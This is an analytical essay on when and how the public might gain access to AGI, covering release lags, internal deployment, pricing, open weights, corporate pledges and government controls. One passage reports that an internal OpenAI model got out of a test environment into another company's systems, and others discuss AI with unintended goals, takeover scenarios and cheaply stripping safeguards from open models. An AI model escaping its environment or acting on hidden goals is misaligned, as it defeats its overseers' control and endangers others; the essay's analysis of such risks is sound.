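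GPT-4 is the only case with a reasonably clear starting point. Seven months passed between the end of its training and its announcement, which is within Kokotajlo's range. For Mythos Preview and Astra, only the minimum delay is known. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, so at least about three months passed before the public got Fable 5. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused some of its internal use of Astra, so the company was using the model at least four weeks before ordinary customers got it.

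The public may have learned of the mathematics model sooner than Kokotajlo's range suggests. If the model had trained for less than a month when it solved the 100 problems, OpenAI might have announced the results only weeks after the model became able to produce them. In that case, most of the release gap comes after the announcement.

For models the public can now use, the wait after announcement has become shorter. GPT-2's full version took nine months, while GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale immediately. The public is still waiting for a Mythos model without safeguards, seven months after Anthropic announced the Preview, and the mathematics model had not been released by mid-October. Leaving out these unfinished waits makes the typical wait look too short.

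Frequent releases also don't prove that companies release models soon after finishing them. OpenAI launched Astra a little under two months after its previous family of models, and GPT-6.2 Astra two and a half months after that. A company could release models that often and still have held each one for a year.

Faster progress could also leave the public further behind, even if the gap between internal and public models stays the same number of months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, a gap of three to nine months means the internal model can complete tasks 1.3 to 2.4 times as long as the public one can. If it doubles every four months, the internal model can complete tasks 1.7 to 4.8 times as long.

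The change in what the public receives at the end of the wait has been clearer. In 2019 it got the full weights of GPT-2. GPT-4's customers got a hosted model that refused some requests but gave everyone much the same abilities. In 2026 the leading developers let approved organisations use abilities that they block for other customers, so we can no longer tell from the word "released" who can use a model or for what.

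### What this suggests about access to AGI

Anyone estimating the chance that the public could use AGI therefore has to specify whether they mean any version or the full version. Three competing companies have all sold their flagship models soon after announcing them, which supports a high probability that customers could buy some version of an announced AGI within a year. These cases give much less reason to expect the full version. As an invented example, a forecaster might reasonably put the chance at 85% for some version and 25% for the full one. News that a company had "released AGI" could fit either outcome.

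The public version could also fail to qualify as AGI, under a definition as broad as the LEAP panel's, if some of its abilities are blocked. Fable 5.2's filters already block work that some occupations depend on, including penetration testing and most biology research.

These restrictions may loosen. Anthropic has added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing and expanded its verification programmes, and its filters now block fewer requests. However, developers have most restricted the abilities they thought would do the most damage if misused, and AGI would probably have more of these abilities. If filters improve more slowly than abilities grow, the public version of each new generation could be missing more of the full model's abilities.

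The sample is also small. Most of the cases come from three companies in a single year, and the companies watch one another closely, so their decisions aren't independent. None of them had AGI at the time. The table can include only models that somebody has disclosed, so if a company has kept a better one secret, the public has less access than the table suggests.

### Use inside the company first

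*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The report predicts that companies will keep a growing number of their best systems in-house, possibly for as long as they are in use.

Their main reason is that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers in an AI company. A model that can do part of their job helps to build a better model, which can then do more of it, so the leading company may increase its lead. Selling the model would show competitors the company's progress and might help them with their own research. Stix and colleagues add that an internal system may have different safeguards and permissions from the version on sale, so tests of the public version may reveal little about it.

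Developers have so far kept selling their best announced models. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for its ability to speed up AI development, but still put it on sale the day it announced it. Google used Argon on its own software, where it reported a rise of more than 35% in code submitted by AI agents. It also sold Argon to outside programmers. Either company could still have a better model in-house. In July 2026, before Astra came out, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. According to Стандарт, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. In response, OpenAI slowed some of its development and strengthened its controls before launching Astra.

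Outsiders learn about internal use mainly from what companies choose to publish. Pistillo and colleagues, in Apollo's follow-up report this year, describe these disclosures as sporadic, with each company using its own measures. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Readers can't compare these figures without knowing how many people each company employs in research and how it counts an agent's workday. Neither figure measures how much better the agents are than the models on sale.

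Three independent organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. If testers examine only models that are due for release, they will miss any model a company intends to keep for itself. METR's review of Anthropic did cover unreleased models, but Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from the published version.

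### The argument over building AGI in secret

Kokotajlo expects the first AGI to be kept secret for some months unless somebody prevents it. He thinks the leaders of the company that built it would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up and a government order to stop. AI would be doing much of the research, so few employees would need to know. But he expects the leaders to tell the White House, because a president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down.

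He thinks this would be dangerous even if everyone involved meant well. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, with little outside criticism. In his view, the most likely result is that the developers wrongly believe the AI is safe when it has goals they didn't intend. If the system did work as intended, the same few people would have enormous power. They could use it to take over the government, or might be tempted to do something less extreme, such as protecting themselves from prosecution for risks they had taken earlier.

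Kokotajlo used to believe that openness about AGI was bad for humanity. He feared it would cause an intense race that someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power, and he hoped that responsible people could get there first. He changed his mind because he now thinks competitors would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about AGI regardless of what the American public is told. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, since it hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

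The precedent supports his point about who is likely to be left uninformed, but it is a single case, and spies may learn that a system exists without learning how to build one. Competitors could also gain from an announcement alone, because knowing that a method worked would let them spend billions on it with less fear of wasting the money. One of Anthropic's co-founders defended the cuts to METR's report on similar grounds. These are good reasons to keep training methods confidential, but weaker reasons to hide a system's existence and test scores from legislators, who couldn't oversee a project they had never heard of.

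Kokotajlo accepts some secrecy too. He wouldn't publish the weights, because terrorists could then use them. Once models pass a certain level, he would have companies publish their best internal test scores and their reasons for thinking the systems are safe. He would also have them give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in internal use. He estimates this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems, but says he isn't confident in the argument and is even less confident in the particular policies.

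Kokotajlo's proposal would let the public know that AGI existed, but most people, including small business owners and hospital patients, would still have to wait for the developer to sell it. He says secrecy would be difficult if AGI had to learn continuously from millions of conversations with customers. The developer would then have to sell the system before it became AGI, so customers would already be using it when it did.

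## Why a developer would sell, withhold or give away general AI

A company that has built AGI will have a limited number of chips to run it on. An hour of chip time that serves customers can't also run the company's own experiments, so every sale costs it some research. The company gains by selling the hour when

m + s > v + h

Here m is what customers pay for the hour, less running costs, and s is the value of whatever else the sale brings, such as data or investors' confidence. On the other side, v is what the hour would be worth in the company's own research, and h is the expected cost of copying, misuse and lawsuits. Nobody can measure these quantities for a system that doesn't exist, but we can work out what would raise or lower them.

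### What a sale brings and what it risks

Selling AGI would help a developer pay for its next model. The cost of training frontier models is rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and a company that kept its best system off the market would have to pay for that with revenue from older products or money from investors. Investors may not want to wait for returns. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in April 2026 and was aiming for a stock-market listing, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Investors might be more patient if they knew the company had AGI, but telling them would make the secret much harder to keep.

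Customers also show a developer where its system fails at real work, which test questions reveal poorly.

Waiting to sell a new ability is expensive because its market value falls quickly. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests. They found that it falls about 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score, and 32% a quarter two years later. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, one explanation they suggest but don't test is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, a company that waited three months to sell would miss its most profitable quarter.

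The same figures make selling look less attractive. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that large profits are hard to imagine when a lead over competitors is so brief. A developer might reasonably conclude that it should sell at once, or that it should use its chips for its own research instead.

Selling AGI also helps competitors, who can ask the system many questions and train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Some customers might use AGI for crime, and the victims might sue the developer. Filters and customer vetting, which the leading developers already use for security work, reduce these risks while still allowing most sales.

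A shortage of chips alone would rarely make a company withhold AGI from everyone, because it could charge a very high price and sell computing time only when a customer would pay more than that time was worth to its own research. A high price does less to reduce the risk of copying, since much of that risk comes with the first few customers, however little they buy. A company that refuses to sell at any price is therefore probably more worried about copying, misuse or publicity than about its supply of chips.

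### When research is worth more than sales

AGI that could do AI research would make an hour of chip time more valuable to its developer. Suppose an hour earns $4 from customers and is worth $3 in research, so the company sells it. With AGI, the hour might be worth $15 in research. But customers would also pay more for AGI, and if a drug company offered $20 for the hour, the developer should still sell. AGI strengthens the case for withholding it only if it raises the value of an hour in research by more than it raises what customers will pay.

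Withholding general AI could make sense for a developer if a small lead grows into a large one, as Stix and colleagues expect. A company that thought it was a few months from an unbeatable lead might refuse to sell at any price. There is some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it is uncertain, so companies could draw opposite conclusions from it.

The decision also depends on how quickly a company can use money to get more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year. Over a few months, a company's supply of chips is nearly fixed, and it can rent more only by outbidding other users. Serving customers during that time leaves less computing power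 for research. Over several years, revenue from sales pays for new data centres, which support research. A company therefore has a reason to withhold AGI if it expects the system to improve itself dramatically within months, and to sell it if it expects slower progress.

A developer with competitors usually has more reason to sell AGI. If a competitor already offers an equally capable system, withholding AGI no longer prevents copying, because copiers can learn from the competitor's system, and customers go to the competitor instead. But competition also lowers prices, so each sale earns less. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. A developer whose competitors are a few weeks behind still has little to gain from withholding AGI, but one with a year's lead can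 withhold it without losing many customers. The public would therefore probably wait longest if one company got far ahead.

A developer can also sell a smaller version of its best system. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated that using 10 to 100 times as much computing to train a model can cut the cost of running it to about a tenth without changing its ability, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). A company with AGI could train a cheap model for customers and keep the expensive one for its researchers. The public would benefit, but the model on sale might fall short of AGI.

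### What AGI would cost to run

At LEAP's ceiling of five times the cost of human labour, work that pays a person $50 an hour would cost $250. If the price of a fixed ability falls by a factor of f each year, it reaches the human wage after

ln 5 / ln f

years, which is one year if the price falls fivefold. Researchers have measured very different rates:

| What falls in price | Yearly fall | Time from $250 to $50 |
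|---|---|---|
| A fixed score, average of five tests | 13-fold | 8 months |
| A fixed score in competition mathematics | 12-fold | 8 months |
| A fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 5.3-fold | 12 months |
| A fixed score, counting only better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 17 months |
| Tokens across the whole market, adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold | 38 months |
| Computing, counting only better chips | 1.5-fold | 48 months |

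The 13-fold figure comes from Emberson and Roodman. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 answered science questions for about 30 cents each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for 0.04 cents a question.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the separate figures for mathematics, science and algorithms in *The Price of Progress*. For April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price per token, and tracked the models that offered the best score for the money. Counting tokens matters because newer models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI had earlier compared prices per token and found that they fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting tokens, and partly to better coverage and leaving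 out the first years of the market.

Their estimates only loosely support a fivefold fall in price. The 90% interval for the science questions runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold, so reaching the human wage would take from 8 to 22 months. The software test, SWE-bench Verified, is the closest of the three to paid work. Its central estimate was a 4.7-fold fall, but this is based on only 13 data points, and the interval includes a price rise.

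*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates the price trend for the whole market by combining 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from test scores. The price per token for a given capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. This decline is slower than in estimates that follow only the best bargains, partly because Zhu covers the whole market and partly because the period is later. Zhu's price index didn't fall at all in the last seven months of the period.

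An earlier version of Zhu's paper also reported a result for the price of a completed task, which would have directly tested the fivefold rate. Zhu withdrew it in the November 2026 version. The tokens each model used per task were counted only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume the same counts for earlier months. The price per task rose under two methods of calculation and fell under a third, and none of the three results ruled out a change in the opposite direction. These data therefore neither support nor contradict Gundlach and colleagues.

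Zhu also found that almost all the decline came from new models that offered more ability at about the same price. Models already on sale got only about 7% cheaper a year. At that rate, an AGI that cost $250 an hour would take 23 years to reach $50. If only one developer had AGI, and it had no reason to release a cheaper replacement, customers could wait a long time for a price that competition would produce in a year or two.

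The starting price could also be far above LEAP's ceiling. Although reaching any given score gets cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the record-holding model at the time gets 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because each improvement requires larger models and longer reasoning. They warn that access to the best models may become concentrated among wealthier users. If the first AGI cost 50 times as much as a person and its price then fell fivefold a year, it would fall to LEAP's ceiling after 17 months and to the human wage after 29.

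Toby Ord argues that this burden will last. He thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which customers must pay for each time they use the model. He estimates that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of using 100 times as much computing when the model runs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls fast and that there is little data on reinforcement learning. Both could be right, since the newest ability may always be expensive even if each older one soon becomes cheap. People who can wait a year would then pay far less than people who need the best system now.

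Costs are already low for simple office work. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of 690 workplace tasks, such as sending emails, at an average of 35.5 cents each. That would cover about 26 seconds of work by a person paid $50 an hour. Running costs may not be the main reason AI finds longer work harder. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, modelled which tasks AI can complete for between a quarter and 1/32 of what a person would cost. Models failed more often on longer tasks, but when they succeeded, the longer tasks were more likely to be within budget.

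Failures also add to the cost. If each attempt costs $20, checking it costs another $10 and half the attempts succeed, a finished piece of work costs $60. A system whose price per attempt matches the human wage is still too expensive for a customer who has to pay someone to check everything.

High running costs would affect who uses AGI first. Suppose AGI costs $250 to do an hour's worth of human work, whatever the job. That is half what an employer spends on an AI researcher who costs $500 an hour, but ten times the wage of a clerk who earns $25. The developer's own laboratory would therefore be among the first places where AGI saved money. Even a company with no wish for secrecy might use AGI internally for a year before it had a product most people could afford.

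### Open weights as a second route

Whatever the first builder decided, the public could also get AGI from another company that published its own system's weights. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months on computer-security tasks. Gundlach and colleagues note that Epoch AI found a lag of about a year in 2024, but the methods differ, so the lag may not have shrunk that much. Open models may also do better on tests than in practical use if their developers train them with the tests in mind.

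These lags are measured from the release of a closed model. Kokotajlo guessed in his AI Futures Project essay that AGI would be kept secret for three to nine months. With a four-month lag after that, the public would get the weights 7 to 13 months after the ability first existed, even if the first builder released its model on the day it announced it. If the first builder never released AGI, open developers couldn't copy its answers and might take longer.

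Most people couldn't run an open AGI at home. Many of the best open models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. This reduces computation, but the machine still has to hold all the parameters in memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, and a good home graphics card holds a few dozen. The best open models small enough for such a card match the frontier within a year, according to Epoch AI. Until a small enough model caught up, most users would rent an open AGI from a hosting company. This would feel much like using a closed one, but many companies could offer it, competition would keep the price close to the cost of the hardware, and no single seller could withdraw it.

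Mark Zuckerberg said in early 2024 that Meta would build AGI and open-source it, and representatives of the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a similar intention a year later, according to AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025). Companies' actions since then have been mixed. DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Xiaomi, were still publishing weights in September 2026. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer that August, but it has also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can give away one model and keep a better one, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it published the weights of gpt-oss but not its flagship.

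The lag could persist as long as developers keep publishing research and selling models that others can learn from, but it could also shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that extra computing brings diminishing returns, so models built on small budgets will approach the performance of the best. Cheaper inference helps too, since a tenfold fall in running costs lets a user afford a model ten times as large. But the paper measures the gap by prediction error, and a small difference in error could still separate a system that can run a month-long project from one that can't.

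Developers could also stop publishing their weights altogether. A company that is behind the leaders loses little revenue by publishing, and it gains users and pushes down competitors' prices. If it caught up and had the only AGI, or one of two, it would be giving away something worth a fortune. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, which makes that harder to justify. So although the four-month lag is a reasonable guide to when somebody outside the leading companies could build AGI, it doesn't reliably indicate whether they would publish it.

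### Whether anyone should publish AGI's weights

People who had downloaded an AGI's weights could keep using it through a suspension like Fable 5's. They could adapt it to their own language or profession, and use it without showing a company their medical records or business plans. Publishing the weights would also prevent a few executives from deciding who may use the most valuable technology in the world. This is the best argument for publishing them, because it applies even if those executives are honest and charge a fair price.

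AI Frontiers argues that publishing AGI would be a terrible mistake because people would soon remove any safeguards. The training methods that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests can also teach it to stop refusing. People removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees. A company that finds a fault in a hosted system can repair it or switch it off, but it can't recall copies people already downloaded.

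With its safeguards removed, AGI could give anyone expert help in virology or computer security without ever refusing. If ten million people downloaded it and one in a million wanted to commit mass murder, ten people would have that help. A hosting company could try to detect them, but nobody could monitor a copy on a private computer. Defenders would have AGI too, but AI Frontiers replies that the United States and its allies already have excellent scientists and so would gain less than their enemies. That reply is fair for national laboratories but much less so for small hospitals and water companies, which have few security experts and could gain a lot. Whether AGI would help attackers or defenders more also depends on the threat, because a company can install a software fix in a day, but a vaccine takes months to test and produce.

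The article's largest claim is that AGI without restraints would spread and improve itself, like an invasive species, until it replaced humans as the dominant beings on Earth. For that to happen, the AGI would have to seek resources on its own and obtain enough computing power without anyone stopping it, and neither follows from the definition of AGI. The cost of running it would limit its spread at first, but if that cost fell fivefold a year, the limit would soon weaken. A developer that had relied on this limit when it published the AGI could not then take it back.

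Some of the benefits of publishing a model's weights don't require publication. Several competing sellers could keep prices down, and Kokotajlo's proposal to give 10,000 outside researchers monitored access would allow much of the independent checking. Neither would give people a copy that no company or government could take away. Publication would, but it would give everyone else a copy too. If the system could help a few people kill thousands, the danger of publication seems greater than the benefit, at least until defences against such attacks exist. A developer can delay publication until then, but can't undo it. A thief or an insider might publish the weights anyway, and AI Frontiers notes that AI models have often leaked.

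### Promises about AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to using any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoiding uses that unduly concentrate power. It doesn't promise everyone access to the system. OpenAI could keep AGI in-house, sell medicines the AGI designed and argue that everyone had benefited. The charter also promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, any project that comes close to AGI first, if that project shares its values and takes safety seriously. It says a typical trigger for this would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Leaders of competing companies now talk about AGI on roughly that timescale, and OpenAI is still competing with them. It can say that no competitor qualifies, because it decides which projects share its values.

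Contracts bind more firmly, because the other party can go to court. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest shareholder, once contained a clause that would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created AGI, as defined in the charter. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI and Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement. The public could have lost one of the main sellers of OpenAI's models just as the models became most valuable.

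The companies removed the clause in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however capable they become. The Irish Times instead reports that Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence after 2032. In exchange, OpenAI may sell through any cloud company, though its products must launch on Microsoft's service first. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) describes another revision in July, but its main term, the end of Microsoft's exclusive access, was already in the April deal.

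The new terms give the public more than one possible seller for any AGI that OpenAI commercialises, but they may not help if OpenAI keeps a model for its own research. OpenAI told The Irish Times that it was winding down transfers of frontier research to Microsoft, except what Microsoft needs to sell products. OpenAI also still pays Microsoft 20% of its sales revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Until OpenAI reaches the cap, this slightly favours keeping AGI in-house, because internal use brings in no sales revenue to share. In the earlier example, OpenAI would keep $16 of a customer's $20, barely more than the $15 the hour was worth in research.

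Company policies are easier to change. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous models, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can argue that a pause by one company achieves little if another overtakes it. But the pledge mattered most when competitors were close, and it no longer applies then. The change makes Anthropic more likely to build AGI soon, but doesn't determine who could use it. With a long lead, Anthropic might pause, and it would also be under the least pressure to sell.

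Kokotajlo wants the heads of AI companies to promise publicly not to build AGI in secret. Secrecy would hide any breach, so he also wants companies to let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

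## What governments can require, forbid or take over

A government can overrule a developer's decision about who may use a model, as the United States did when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026. Governments have much stronger powers to keep a system from the public than to make a company provide one. The table lists the strongest existing instrument for each kind of state action.

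| Aim | Strongest existing instrument | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or stop development | US export controls on advanced chips | Denying foreign developers hardware |
| Restrict who may use a system | US export controls on models, and the EU's AI Act | Cutting off foreign users within hours, or removing a model from the European market |
| Take control of a system | US Defense Production Act | Putting the government's orders ahead of other customers' |
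| Widen access | Competition law | Making a dominant company deal with its rivals, often after years in court |

### Slowing or stopping development

Congress has not passed a law that lets a federal agency stop an American company from training a model on the grounds that it would be too capable. The government's main way to slow AI development is to restrict foreign access to advanced chips, and it has both loosened and tightened those restrictions within a year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. A bill before Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act,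 would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. These measures could delay a Chinese AGI, but they don't slow American companies.

Many people in the industry want governments to be able to slow all AI companies. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Someone could sign it without wanting a pause now. Dario Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" went further, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, which lets outsiders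 see what is happening but doesn't slow development.

President Trump rejected the idea, and at the end of September he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Earlier that month, after he met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what the two countries may build.

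*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing China is a mistake because the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and haste might leave both countries with a system that nobody controls. It also suggests that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, the United States could slow down at less risk than its leaders suppose. But a secret Chinese programme would look much the same from outside as no programme, so this argument is unlikely to persuade a government that already distrusts China.

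A deliberate slowdown is one of the disruptions that AI Impacts' HLMI dates leave out, and how much it matters depends on how soon the forecaster expects AGI. Suppose two forecasters both see a 25% chance of a one-year pause beginning soon. The first gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2042 without a pause, and 47% by the end of 2041. Her corrected figure for 2042 is

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 47% = 49%

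The second gives 25% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2028. His corrected figure for 2028 is 44%. A decades-long ban would change both forecasts far more, but the two governments announced nothing close to one in September.

The 25% is invented, and it seems high while the president opposes any pause. But his opposition is a poor guide to policy in the 2030s, when someone else will be in office, and it may not be a good guide even to next year. His executive order of 2 June 2026 ruled out using its review process to create mandatory licensing of AI models, yet ten days later his administration forced two models off the market. A serious accident could change the policy just as quickly. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters for separate estimates under different diplomatic and policy scenarios. Readers could then apply their own probability of a slowdown and update it as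 the news changes.

### Taking a model off the market

Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 pm on the 12th, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and said that day that it had to disable both models. Such speed is possible because American export rules cover technology as well as goods. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, according to Lawfare. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had often sent such letters about chip equipment bound for China. An under secretary at the department later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global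 (2026).

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Restricting access can therefore slow development too, because researchers who can't use their company's best model get less done.

The legal basis was weaker than the result suggests. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited two provisions. One permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, as Harvard Law Review points out, concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The order, however, applied to nearly all foreigners. The government lifted the controls before the courts could decide whether they were lawful.

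Anthropic made concessions to get US export controls on its Fable and Mythos models lifted. It agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models", according to a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but launched it for a small group of partners instead because the government asked. Sam Altman said he had no objection to safety testing but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers."

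Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and registration before release for services offered to the public that could influence opinion.

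The EU's AI Act and China's 2023 rules do little about AGI that a company keeps to itself. The AI Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, and the Chinese rules exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public. A company that wants to avoid regulators in either place therefore has one more reason to keep its best system in-house.

### A review with unpublished rules

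The order of 2 June also told agencies to design a voluntary review of American models. Developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, whom the government would help choose, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials finished the framework by early August but kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that they still hadn't published it, so nobody outside the process knew which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

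*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote for the Center for American Progress, argues that the review is voluntary in name only because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The Center is an advocacy group hostile to the administration, but the case of GPT-5.6 supports its argument. OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the arrangement, but it complied and opened the model widely only after the administration approved. Conner worries that a president could use the same discretion to give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. He has no evidence that this has happened, but because the rules are secret, any evidence would be hard to find.

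In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a security review before release is reasonable. She wants the government to publish the level of ability that triggers a review, as it has long done for encryption, but to keep its test methods secret. Companies and forecasters could then estimate whether a given model faced a delay.

So far the delays have been short. The public waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6 and lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks. An AGI would probably alarm officials more than either model did. A forecaster who thought a developer had an 80% chance of releasing AGI within a year, and that the government would block a quarter of such releases or delay them past the deadline, would lower the 80% to 60%. For a typical long-range forecast, state action seems likely to affect the chance of release more than the chance that somebody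 builds AGI.

### Oversight of models nobody has released

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers unreleased models. The companies agreed to monitor models during training and deployment, set up internal teams to check the controls, and bring in outside auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls and a committee of each board reviewing compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

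No court can enforce the accord directly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) points out that such commitments can still shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A victim's lawyer might one day cite them. An auditor might learn that a company had AGI months before its customers did, but the accord is about safety and doesn't oblige the company to sell it.

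State law is binding but similarly limited. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Illinois and California also have laws on audits. Officials can learn from these disclosures and audits how a company manages its risks, which can help a legislature decide whether to act, but the laws give the public no right to use any AI system.

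Congress may add to this. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Both remained proposals at the start of December. The Democrats' majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so they would need Republican votes to pass any law that Trump vetoes.

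### Access in different countries

A system sold to the public in one country may be unavailable in another because the government bans it or the developer chooses not to offer it there. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. Italians couldn't use ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 after their data-protection authority objected to it.

Suppose an American company has an 80% chance of putting AGI on general sale by some date, and a given country has a 70% chance of getting it by then if the company does. People in that country then have a 56% chance of access from that company by that date. Citizens of the developer's own country usually have better odds, although the suspension of Fable 5 cut off Americans too. Open weights would reduce these differences because downloaded copies cross borders easily, but running them would still require chips that some countries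 can't buy.

### Owning the system

A government that wanted more than a veto could try to take control. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes how much control the US government already has over arms manufacturers without owning them. It is their main customer, it can place staff in their factories, and under the Defense Production Act it can make companies disclose their capabilities and fill its orders first. If it made an AI company put government orders first, those orders could use chips that would otherwise serve the public. Outright seizure is harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills without authority from Congress.

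Several proposals would settle ownership before AGI exists. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Others want a joint project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network. Intelsat gave its members votes according to their investment and use. Bostrom's alternative, Open Global Investment, would leave AGI with companies but let people and governments worldwide buy shares in them.

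| Arrangement | Owner | Who could use the system |
|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | Agencies and contractors it chose, and the public if it released a version |
| Project like CERN | Member governments | Their researchers first, and others as the treaty provided |
| Project like Intelsat | Member governments, by investment | Customers of the members, if the members agreed to sell |
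| Open Global Investment | Shareholders in many countries | Anyone the company would sell to and the host government allowed |

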